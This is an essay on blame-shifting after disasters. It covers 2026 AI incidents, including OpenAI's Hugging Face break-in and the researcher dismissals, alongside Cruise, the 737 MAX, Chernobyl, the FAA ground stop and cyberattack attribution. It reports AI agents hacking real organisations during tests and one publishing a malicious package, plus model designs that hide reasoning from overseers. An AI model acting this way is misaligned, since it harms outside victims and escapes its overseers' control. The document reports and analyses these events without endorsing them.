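AI developers hire specialist firms to test what their models can do, so they can also point to a contractor when a test goes wrong. Meta named one such contractor, Irregular, in August 2026.

Naming a contractor may be accurate. If a contractor leaves a test network connected to the internet, it has made a serious mistake, and the public should know which company did it, since it may also be testing other developers' models. But how the blame should be divided depends on who specified the test environment and who checked it, whether the developer had removed the model's safeguards, and who was monitoring the run and could have stopped it. A developer that supplied an unrestricted model and never inspected the test network would share the blame even if the contractor had misconfigured the network.

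OpenAI ran the Hugging Face tests itself, so it had no contractor to blame. If developers find that outside testing reduces the blame they get, they may outsource more of their riskiest tests. That could make testing safer if the outsiders are better at isolating models, or more dangerous if each company assumes the other is watching.

### Blaming the user: the Raine case

AI companies may also find it convenient to blame the user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without stopping the conversations.

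OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam Raine's death, if a cause could be identified, resulted at least partly from his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. Its terms barred minors from using the product without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. The company also argued that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

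Some of this argument is ordinary legal defence. A company in a lawsuit has to raise the fault of others early or risk losing the right to, and the risk the person already faced is relevant to what caused the death. The argument from the terms of use is weaker. OpenAI called the use unforeseeable, among other things, but its terms forbid children to use the product without permission and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm, so the company had foreseen that people might do these things. The terms show that OpenAI knew of the danger, but not that it took reasonable steps against it.

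"Misuse" also means more here than a criminal ordering a hack. It covers any use that breaks the terms, including use by a vulnerable person whose condition the product may have worsened. California's AB 316 would not remove this defence, because it still allows evidence about the fault of others. Under comparative negligence, a jury that accepted the argument could reduce the parents' damages.

### Policies that prevent blame in advance

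OpenAI wrote its terms of use long before Adam Raine's death, so its defence also shows how a company's choice of policies can prepare it for blame. Hood describes four such choices: following fixed procedures, doing what everyone else does, leaving individuals to bear the risk, and avoiding the risky activity altogether.

AI companies both accept and deflect blame. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity that triggered it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. When California sued OpenAI, the company appealed to common practice, replying that every major laboratory had found the same problem. Terms of use leave risks with customers, and warnings in share offerings leave risks with investors. Harvard Gazette reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering warns that AI could pose an "existential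 threat to humanity". This would make it hard for investors to claim later that the company had hidden the risk, although Anthropic may also sincerely believe the warning.

Some of these policies serve the public better than others. The 30-minute rule will protect managers if an employee ignores it, but it also corrects a mistake, since staff had let a suspicious run continue in June. Pausing does even more to reduce both harm and blame. OpenAI halted some of its training over the summer and put its largest planned run on hold, which delayed its research considerably. It later paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the House Democrats asked it to keep that pause until independent oversight exists. Whether OpenAI paused out of fear or conscience matters little if the pause gives it time to fix the problem. Terms of use serve the public less well because they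 can shift blame to the user without making the product any safer.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside team from METR and Redwood Research. The two sides agree on some of the events but disagree about nearly all the reasons.

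Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives the fullest account. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who had been on the outside team, of the leak. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to him on the app Signal to disappear.

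OpenAI says the three employees it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

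The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that he had communicated improperly with METR, and gave no details and nothing in writing. He calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for a different reason, repeatedly accessing an executive's email, although she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

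All three had pressed the company to cooperate more with outsiders. They had also argued against designs that would hide a model's reasoning, which investigators used to understand the Hugging Face attack. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, in the letter of 8 October, they said they had acted within the norms of the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with executives and board members. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

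The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI had reason to investigate a real news story, and deleted messages to a suspected source would worry most employers. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled or how. The House Democrats asked it to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. Nguyen and colleagues call the dismissals "telling", but their timing alone cannot establish a motive.

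On this evidence, the accusation against OpenAI is closer to retaliation than to scapegoating. The company allegedly punished the researchers, who could have helped outsiders assign blame correctly, but it did not blame them for the Hugging Face break-in or claim that their conduct had contributed to it.

The dismissals can do harm even if OpenAI's account is true. Korbak reports that former colleagues have become afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. After an incident, investigators depend on employees who know which warnings managers received, and those employees may keep quiet if they can't tell which conversations could get them fired. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but that has not happened. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI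 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### Admitting a breach

Companies sometimes accept blame early. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that one of the models had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

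Anthropic blamed a faulty test setup. This puts the fault with the people who ran the tests, and Nguyen and colleagues would want an inquiry to begin with them. But a setup error can explain only how the models reached real targets, not why they went on to attack them. In some tests, the models may have attacked a real company because they mistook it for part of the exercise. The timing also made the disclosure less damaging, because OpenAI was already the main subject of public anger.

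OpenAI responded less promptly to another breach, in which its agents got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It gave notice late, though it did then admit the breach. Late notice keeps the victim from closing the security hole or checking what was taken, and gives the public a second reason to blame the company.

Such a delay can have an innocent explanation. OpenAI has spent months reviewing its agents' activities and notifying the organisations they affected, so it may have discovered some breaches long after they happened. The fairest measure of its candour is therefore the time between discovering a breach and telling the victim, but outsiders often cannot measure this because only the company knows when it found out. Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen further incidents disclosed by outside researchers or the companies involved since the Hugging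 Face case.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

A crash in San Francisco shows how much a company can lose by leaving facts out of its account of an incident. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

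Cruise had a strong defence for the original collision, since the human driver had caused it and fled. The next day, Cruise staff met regulators, intending to play them the full video. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, internet problems probably interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The investigators found poor judgement, a hostile attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the crash, but no proof of a plan to deceive.

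California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. Cruise later paid roughly $2.1 million in penalties to a state regulator and two federal agencies over its reporting of the crash. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on them.

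The penalties mattered far less to Cruise than the loss of its permits and the regulators' trust. It's unclear exactly how much of that loss came from the omission. The dragging was a serious defect that might have led to a suspension anyway, and General Motors also cited cost and growing competition when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. But because Cruise didn't describe the dragging on the first day, it had to defend its honesty as well as its software, and regulators had less reason to believe it when it said it had fixed the fault.

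In July 2026, OpenAI did better in one respect by telling Hugging Face and the public within about a day of making the connection, but it was slower to disclose the rest. According to Fortune (2026), its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was continuing, and the company disclosed the warnings of May and June only in late August. A company that doesn't yet know the facts has good reason not to guess, but Cruise's staff already knew the most important fact.

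### The 737 MAX and the cost of a wrong answer

With Cruise, the missing information came out within weeks and nobody else was hurt. Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a misleading explanation lasts longer. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, so a new automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had not told airline pilots that the system existed.

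Boeing's public response in November drew attention to the crew. Boeing pointed out that pilots on the same plane's previous flight had met the same fault and stopped it with a standard procedure, and that the preliminary report did not state whether the crew on the fatal flight had done so. This was true, but Boeing left out that the earlier crew had help from an off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit, and that the procedure assumed pilots would quickly recognise an unfamiliar fault while several alarms went off at once.

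Suspicion fell on Lion Air, which had a poor safety record. In private messages from 2017, made public in 2020, a Boeing employee had called the airline's staff idiots for considering simulator training for the 737 MAX. Boeing had wanted airlines to avoid such training because it made the plane more expensive to adopt.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots of the procedure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, a MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed and killed 157 people.

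The second crash involved a different airline and crew but the same system, MCAS. By then Boeing had told pilots about MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew switched off the electric controls that MCAS was using, as the procedure required. But they could not turn the manual wheel, probably because the plane was going too fast, and when they switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and it did not carry passengers in the United States again until the end of 2020. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the regulator about MCAS.

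The pilots' actions also mattered. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the design of MCAS, poor maintenance and poor coordination in the cockpit. American investigators later argued that the Ethiopian crew had also made mistakes, such as leaving the engines at high power. Boeing's early emphasis on the crew was persuasive partly because it was somewhat true. But better piloting would not have removed the defect from the hundreds of other planes already in service.

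The same problem could arise with AI, though this is an inference from aircraft to software. In the hospital shutdown, the developer might blame the technician who reused a password, and the technician would be partly at fault. But if the hospital fired the technician and investigators stopped there, every other hospital using the agent would still be running the same model.

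## How governments deflect and assign blame

Officials often have a part in a disaster because they approved the system that failed, ran it or neglected to regulate it. They have the same reasons as companies to avoid blame, but unlike companies, they can appoint the investigators, prosecute the people they hold responsible and change the law.

### Why officials fear blame

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular policies than about getting credit for popular ones. It attributes this to voters' negativity bias, meaning that they are more sensitive to losses than to gains.

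Suppose a policy gives $100 each to 60 of 100 voters and costs the other 40 $100 each. The group gains $2,000 overall. But if losing a dollar affects people's votes twice as strongly as gaining one, the policy earns the politician 60 units of gratitude and 80 units of anger, so a politician who wants to be re-elected will avoid it.

Weaver describes eight strategies that follow from this fear. The examples in the last column apply them to the hospital shutdown.

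| Strategy | What officials do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agenda | Keep a costly choice from coming up | Hold no vote on rules for medical AI |
| Redefine the issue | Find an option that hides or spreads the losses | Add a small charge to every hospital bill instead of a large one to developers |
| Throw good money after bad | Spend money so that voters don't feel a loss | Pay the hospitals' costs from public funds |
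| Pass the buck | Make somebody else take the unpopular decision | Ask an expert agency whether to ban the agent |
| Find a scapegoat | Blame somebody else, fairly or not | Blame the previous government for approving the agent |
| Jump on the bandwagon | Switch to the popular side | Support a ban after opposing one |
| Circle the wagons | Spread blame so widely that nobody gets much | Have all parties take the decision together |
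| "Stop me before I kill again" | Give up the power to make a tempting choice | Pass a law that suspends such agents automatically after a death |

The fear of blame can also discourage officials from taking on a duty. If a government licenses AI models, it shares the blame when a licensed model causes harm. A government without a licensing scheme can say that the developer made the decision. This is an inference from Weaver's argument, and it would hold only if voters didn't blame the government for having no scheme.

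The evidence for Weaver's argument is mixed. Later research on pensions and unemployment benefits found that voters punish governments for cuts but reward them about equally for expansions, so the negativity bias may not affect elections as directly as he assumed. Deflecting blame may also be a poor way to keep support. Survey experiments in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found that elected executives who accepted blame for a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of them as leaders. But surveys don't capture some of the consequences of accepting blame, which can end a minister's career or help someone sue the government.

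### Framing contests

*Crisis exploitation* (2009), by Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell, tries to explain why some leaders escape blame and others don't. It describes the aftermath of a crisis as a framing contest over what happened, how serious it was, who caused it and what should follow.

People dispute how much the event matters as part of the contest over blame. They can treat it as an unfortunate incident that requires no change, a threat to arrangements worth defending, or an opportunity to replace ones that have failed. Officials often prefer to call it an incident. The crisis researcher Resodihardjo (2023) explains in *Blame Games* that if people agree there was no crisis, nobody has to answer for one. Even when people agree that something went badly wrong, they tend to blame front-line staff or organisations if they see it as an isolated event, and ministers only if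 they see it as a symptom of something larger.

The dispute is also about the cause. People in office usually prefer a cause outside their control, such as a storm, while their critics look for one within it, such as a warning that a minister ignored.

Critics then have to choose whether to blame the government, and the government has to choose whether to accept responsibility or deny it. If the critics hold back, the government will probably escape blame. If they attack and the government denies responsibility, either side may win.

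A similar contest decides what happens to the policy. Critics can demand complete or limited change, and defenders can resist all change or try to contain it. When both sides are moderate, the result is usually a modest reform, but when neither will compromise, it is either deadlock or a large change imposed by whichever side has the power. *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) argues that deadlock is the more common result when politicians spend their time attacking one another. The two contests can end differently, so a minister may resign while the policy survives, or stay in office while the policy is changed.

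Boin and his colleagues drew on 15 crises, including Hurricane Katrina, the 2004 train bombings in Madrid and the 2002 floods in Germany. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, visited the flooded towns in rubber boots a few weeks before an election, which he narrowly won. Few people thought he had caused the floods, so he could present himself as the man dealing with them.

The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 was a natural disaster, so the political dispute in Sweden and Norway was about how their governments responded. More than 500 Swedes died, many of them on holiday in Thailand, and the Swedish government was slow to help the survivors. Prime Minister Göran Persson complained that officials had not kept him informed, and the disaster badly damaged him politically. Norway's prime minister, Kjell Magne Bondevik, admitted mistakes early and faced much less criticism, though Norway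 had also lost far fewer people.

The comparison suggests that leaders do better when the cause looks external and when they have not been in office long. New leaders can also support reform more easily because the failed policy was someone else's. An expert inquiry tends to be less dangerous to a leader than a committee of political opponents, although an expert commission held Persson ultimately responsible. The comparison covers only 15 cases, and Boin and his colleagues present these patterns as hypotheses to test.

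### Chernobyl and the choice of culprit

Blaming people who really are partly at fault for a disaster can still protect a dangerous technology. Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test on 26 April 1986. About 30 people died within months, and radioactive material spread across Europe.

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design with two weaknesses that mattered that night. First, when its cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction sped up, which produced more heat and more steam. Second, the control rods, which were supposed to slow the reaction, had graphite sections attached. If the operators had withdrawn the rods almost completely, an emergency shutdown could cause a power surge, because inserting all the rods at once made the graphite briefly speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core.

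In August 1986, Soviet officials explained the Chernobyl accident to experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. The agency's advisory group, INSAG, based its first report largely on their account. INSAG published a revised report in 1992, after the Soviet Union produced new studies.

| | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | The operators' errors and violations | The reactor's design |
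| Control rods | Did not recognise that inserting them could add to the surge | Treated their design as a probable trigger of the surge |
| The operators | Had broken essential safety rules | Had made serious mistakes, but the rules did not forbid some of the things INSAG-1 called violations |

The Chernobyl operators ran the reactor at a dangerously low power with too few control rods in the core. But Soviet engineers had noticed a problem with the rods in 1983, at a plant in Lithuania, and the designers had not corrected it. The operators' instructions contained no warning that the shutdown button could make matters worse. INSAG-7 therefore found fault with the organisations that designed and regulated Soviet reactors as well as with the plant.

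By then the Soviet government had acted on the first account. In 1987 a court sentenced the plant's director, its chief engineer and his deputy to ten years each. Chernobyl's three undamaged reactors were operating again by the end of that year. The government kept its other RBMKs running and opened new ones in Lithuania and Russia.

Soviet engineers modified the control rods and the fuel after the Chernobyl accident, which suggests that officials privately took the design problem seriously. The emphasis on the operators' mistakes therefore mostly protected the nuclear programme from public doubt about whether such reactors should run at all. It is hard to know how much difference this made, because the country needed the electricity and might have kept the reactors anyway.

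The experts in Vienna depended on the Soviet government for their evidence, much as METR depended on OpenAI. INSAG corrected its account six years later, after it received better information.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

In November 2026, the Trump administration faced a dispute over how to frame a much less deadly failure. Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026) reports that air traffic control centres began to receive unstable radar and communications data at about 3:36 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, thirteen days before Thanksgiving. The FAA stopped departures across the country until about 8:15 p.m., the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The more than 3,500 planes already in the air continued to land safely. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground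 stop issue* reports that airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, disrupting travel for over 1.5 million passengers.

People might have treated this as an isolated failure if other systems had not broken down in the same week. A Microsoft outage affected email. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists the failures that followed the ground stop:

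- On Monday 16 November a problem at JPMorgan Chase delayed online transactions at several large banks, and a fault at United Airlines delayed flights. Chase blamed a software bug.
- On Tuesday 17 November Apple's payment and storage services failed after an internal update, Marriott's customers had trouble signing in, and a classified network at the National Security Agency slowed down during routine maintenance.

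Four explanations of the ground stop competed for attention. Some came from people with an obvious interest in the answer.

| Explanation | Who put it forward | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Old equipment | Donald Trump; Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy; FAA head Bryan Bedford | $50 billion to modernise air traffic control |
| A router installation | Duffy and Bedford; the contractor L3Harris, which blamed incompatible routers | Duffy wanted an investigation of L3Harris; L3Harris wanted a software change from the manufacturer |
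| A new AI tool | Journalists who noticed the timing | An account of whether the tool had contributed |
| A foreign attack | Members of the public and reporters, as a question | Reassurance, or an answer about who did it |

The AI explanation was based on a coincidence. Three days before the ground stop, the FAA had expanded SMART, an AI system that recommends flight schedules, to all 22 of its high-altitude traffic regions. Duffy and the tool's supplier, ASI, denied any connection. The Tribune's *"Don't believe so": US Transportation Secy rules out cyberattack in FAA outage* describes the press conference on Saturday 14 November at which Bedford said he saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related". But the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said his department was still investigating whether AI had contributed, according to *FAA AI Tool Launches Days Before 4,000-Flight Ground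 Stop* (Blake, 2026).

Bedford ruled out AI before he knew exactly what had gone wrong, but he had some evidence. Duffy said all the systems came back once engineers isolated work at a remote site. This points to that work as the cause, rather than the new AI scheduling tool.

### The enemy nobody named

Leaders do not always blame an enemy when they could. The day after the November 2026 ground stop, Duffy said he did not believe a foreign nation was responsible, even though many people already suspected a foreign attack, which would have given leaders an external cause to blame.

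The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* reports that other officials repeated this on 18 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the failures were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of malicious actors. Clayton said threats from Iran had increased but didn't connect them with the outages.

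Their denials are more believable because several organisations had separately reported ordinary faults. These reports are imperfect evidence, since a bank would probably rather admit to a software bug than to a successful hack. There was also a precedent in January 2023, when a computer failure stopped US flights and people feared a cyberattack, but the FAA later found that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

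Officials had their own reasons to avoid naming an enemy. Blaming an attack would have led people to ask why the country's defences had failed and how it would retaliate, and might have scared them away from flying. Blaming old equipment was more useful to the administration, because Duffy was already asking Congress for money to replace it. He called the ground stop "a sign for them to lean in". Trump later said that, if there was a silver lining, it was that Congress now seemed "very receptive" to paying.

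The November 2026 case is evidence that leaders don't always blame a foreign culprit, especially when a domestic explanation suits them better. But one case is not enough to establish how leaders usually behave, and during the COVID-19 pandemic Trump blamed both China and the World Health Organization.

The administration also played down the harm. Mullin called the ground stop "a success" because thousands of planes had landed safely, and Trump described the situation as "fine". Bennie Thompson, a Democrat on the House committee, called Mullin irresponsible for flying to a college football game by private jet that weekend. Thompson also accused the administration of refusing responsibility and blaming others.

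### What the FAA found

On 1 December Bedford gave Congress the findings of a preliminary root-cause analysis, which the FAA was still evaluating. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* gives the sequence. On 21 October a technician from L3Harris, the company that maintains the FAA's network, tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas. He came back on 13 November, not knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. The fault kept the router from configuring itself properly, but he forced the change through. The router then flooded a backup copper line with messages, which overwhelmed older routers elsewhere and made the data unstable at 17 of the 22 regional centres.

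The companies involved gave different accounts. L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and that it had asked the manufacturer to modify the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the manufacturer, said it had received no such request and believed the device had worked as the installer configured it. Cisco, which made the older routers, had not commented.

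These accounts can all be partly true. The same kind of device had gone into the network at least 68 times without trouble, which suggests that something unusual happened in El Dorado. But another one, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, had also malfunctioned, and a sound network should survive one bad installation. Bedford himself described a "dormant vulnerability" in the network's design.

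The FAA had also had a warning in November 2009, when a router problem disrupted air traffic without grounding flights nationwide. The agency then adopted new safeguards for changes to the system, but Bedford told lawmakers he did not think they had been effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. Resodihardjo notes that people generally assign more blame when a crisis recurs, because somebody could have learned from the last one.

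Bedford did not say who was to blame. He told the House subcommittee that the system had been broken for 25 years and that "it's all of our fault", and he asked its members to stop "the blame game" and fix the problem. In Weaver's terms, this is circling the wagons, because nobody loses a job over a fault that everyone shares. Bedford's account is also fair, since the neglect lasted for decades under several governments.

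Duffy was more specific the next day, calling the outage "our vendor's error" at a Senate hearing, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, replied that the department had to supervise contractors at every step. Duffy then conceded that "there should have been far better oversight", as quoted in ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), but insisted that L3Harris should also do the work it was paid for.

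Duffy also said L3Harris had refused to hand over its network logs from the day of the failure. L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access and that officials had been reading the logs at its headquarters since 14 November. Bedford told reporters that the FAA had been unable to interview the technician. A technician who expects to be blamed has little reason to talk, even though he may know best why he went ahead.

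Here too, the choice of explanation affects the remedy. Congress should pay to replace the equipment if its age is the main problem, but if the main problem is careless installation, better supervision would be cheaper and more urgent. It would also have to come first, because the failure happened during the replacement work. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers to the new kind and that only 69 were operational. Without better supervision, a larger budget could lead to more installations like the one in El Dorado.

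Congress was less receptive than Trump had hoped. The $50 billion request was two pages long, and lawmakers from both parties wanted to know where the money would go. The FAA had committed only about $4.5 billion of the $12.5 billion Congress had already provided.

An investigation that Duffy himself requested may provide the best check on the administration's account. On 2 December he asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight of the company. The request could embarrass his department, but it also postpones the question of how much he is to blame.

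### The official inquiries into OpenAI

Governments have investigated the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a company's failure. Nguyen and colleagues, who object to the word "rogue" in public discussion of the case, list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual states.

| Who is asking | What the inquiry or case is about |
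|---|---|
| Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley | OpenAI's part in the hacking, and the "existential risk" of AI products |
| FTC | OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI laboratories |
| Coalition of state attorneys general | Federal regulation of AI |
| California | OpenAI's conduct, first through a subpoena and now in a lawsuit |
| Alabama | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a data breach |
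| Montana | OpenAI, over a data breach |
| Florida | Whether a court should stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight |

The FTC inquiry covers more than the break-in. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

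Resodihardjo points out that the wording of an inquiry's terms of reference determines which people and questions it leaves out. An inquiry into why the agents attacked Hugging Face may never examine the managers who restarted the tests, and one limited to what OpenAI did wrong may never examine the government.

None of the inquiries into OpenAI was announced as an investigation of the government's own failures to act. The attorneys general who wrote about federal regulation come closest, but they are state officials criticising another level of government. Investigators examining the government's role would ask whether any federal agency knew about the warnings of May and June, whether OpenAI had a duty to report them, and who could have ordered the company to stop the tests.

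This gap has ordinary explanations. The FTC and the attorneys general enforce the law against companies and have no general power to judge whether legislators should have passed a better one. OpenAI also controlled the agents and has admitted serious failures, so being the main target doesn't by itself make it a scapegoat. But it is a convenient target for officials of both parties, because they can blame it without faulting their own offices. Hawley and the attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida are Republicans, and California's attorney general is a Democrat.

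A Senate subcommittee has more freedom because it can summon officials as well as executives. It could ask federal agencies what they knew, as senators asked Duffy about L3Harris. The ground stop was easier to investigate because the FAA had a clear duty to supervise its contractor, so an auditor can check whether it met that duty. No federal agency appears to have had a similar duty to inspect OpenAI's test environments. Investigators would have to ask why, and part of the answer would involve Congress's own role.

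## Blaming a foreign state

A government that wrongly blames another country may impose sanctions on it or even attack it, which would do more harm than losing a lawsuit to a wrongly blamed company. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers took over the refrigeration controls at about 700 French shops and spoiled food worth millions of euros. On 9 November France publicly accused a unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and Iran denied it. Three days later the US Treasury secretary said the Iranians had used a Chinese AI model, which brought China into the dispute.

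### From clues to an accusation

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, divides attribution into levels. Technical staff study how the intruders got in and what they did. Analysts then combine this with other intelligence to work out what kind of operation it was and what kind of group could have run it. At the top, officials judge who was responsible and why, and decide how to respond. At each level the evidence becomes less technical and the conclusions depend more on judgement. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty, and argue that the result depends partly on how much time and effort a government thinks the case is worth.

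The hackers used a web interface to start endless defrost cycles in French supermarket fridges, and switched off the temperature alarms. KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reports that France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, identified them through the servers they used, a connection to a propaganda outlet and traces of Farsi. The Paris prosecutor also mentioned network addresses that led to machines in Iran, according to World Journal's *美財長指法國超市冰箱遇駭用中國AI模型 揭「最糟糕組合」*. The prosecutor and ANSSI both named a unit called Shahid Kaveh. Outside experts found the attribution plausible because they had seen the unit practise on Israeli targets before attacking the same kind of system in the West.

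France did not have to say any of this in public. *Public Attribution of Cyber Intrusions* (2020), by the political scientist Florian Egloff, separates finding out who was behind an intrusion, which he calls sense-making, from telling the public what the intrusion means. A government can do the first without the second. France did both, and used the accusation to summon Iran's ambassador and ask for European sanctions.

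Iran's foreign minister replied that a government "unable to manage fridges" was blaming others for its own failures. IBTimes UK's *'Unable To Manage Fridges'* notes that Iran's statements did not address the French evidence. The European Commission expressed solidarity and acknowledged the French finding, but did not independently confirm it. Other governments often have to decide whether to support an accusation without seeing all the evidence behind it.

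### Why governments stay silent

The United States said much less about a similar case. Over the summer, refrigerators at shops on American military bases warmed up overnight and the food spoiled. KJZZ reports that US officials suspect Iran, but the Pentagon has not confirmed that a cyberattack caused the failures. Its inspector general's office said it does not discuss ongoing investigations.

A government may also stay silent to protect its sources. If it identified the attackers by breaking into their computers, publishing the proof would warn them to switch to new ones. It may also be unsure who was responsible. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed in August that an AI agent had broken into government systems, but named no culprit. The security firm that found the attack could not tell which model the agent was running on.

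*Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) advises governments to weigh the quality of their intelligence, the severity of the attack, the diplomatic situation and what they plan to do afterwards. Having no response planned can be a strong reason for silence, because a government that names an attacker and then does nothing looks weak. An accusation can also disrupt trade talks or draw attention to poor defences, as it might have done after the outages of November 2026.

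The accused country may respond with accusations of its own. In August the US Justice Department seized web domains from QTFY, a hacking group it said was sponsored by the Chinese state. *China rejects US cyber smear*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Beijing said the claim lacked evidence and accused America's National Security Agency of attacking China's national time service. A government that hacks other countries may want to avoid such an exchange.

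Staying silent can also do harm, because other likely victims don't get a warning and the public is left to guess who was responsible. Public accusations can also put pressure on the accused state, as American accusations did on China before the two countries' 2015 cyber agreement. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a government that stays silent has good evidence, weak evidence or none.

### When a hacker's act is a state's act

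The standard statement of when a state is responsible under international law for what people do is in the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily.

| The hackers' link to the government | Is the state responsible for the hack? |
|---|---|
| They belong to a state body, such as a military unit | Yes, even if they exceeded their orders |
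| They are private, but the state instructed them or directed or controlled the operation | Yes |
| They are private, and the state gave them money, training or tools | Not for that reason alone |
| They are private, and the state knew and did nothing | Not for the hack itself, though perhaps for failing to stop it |
| They are private, and the state later adopted the hack as its own | Yes |

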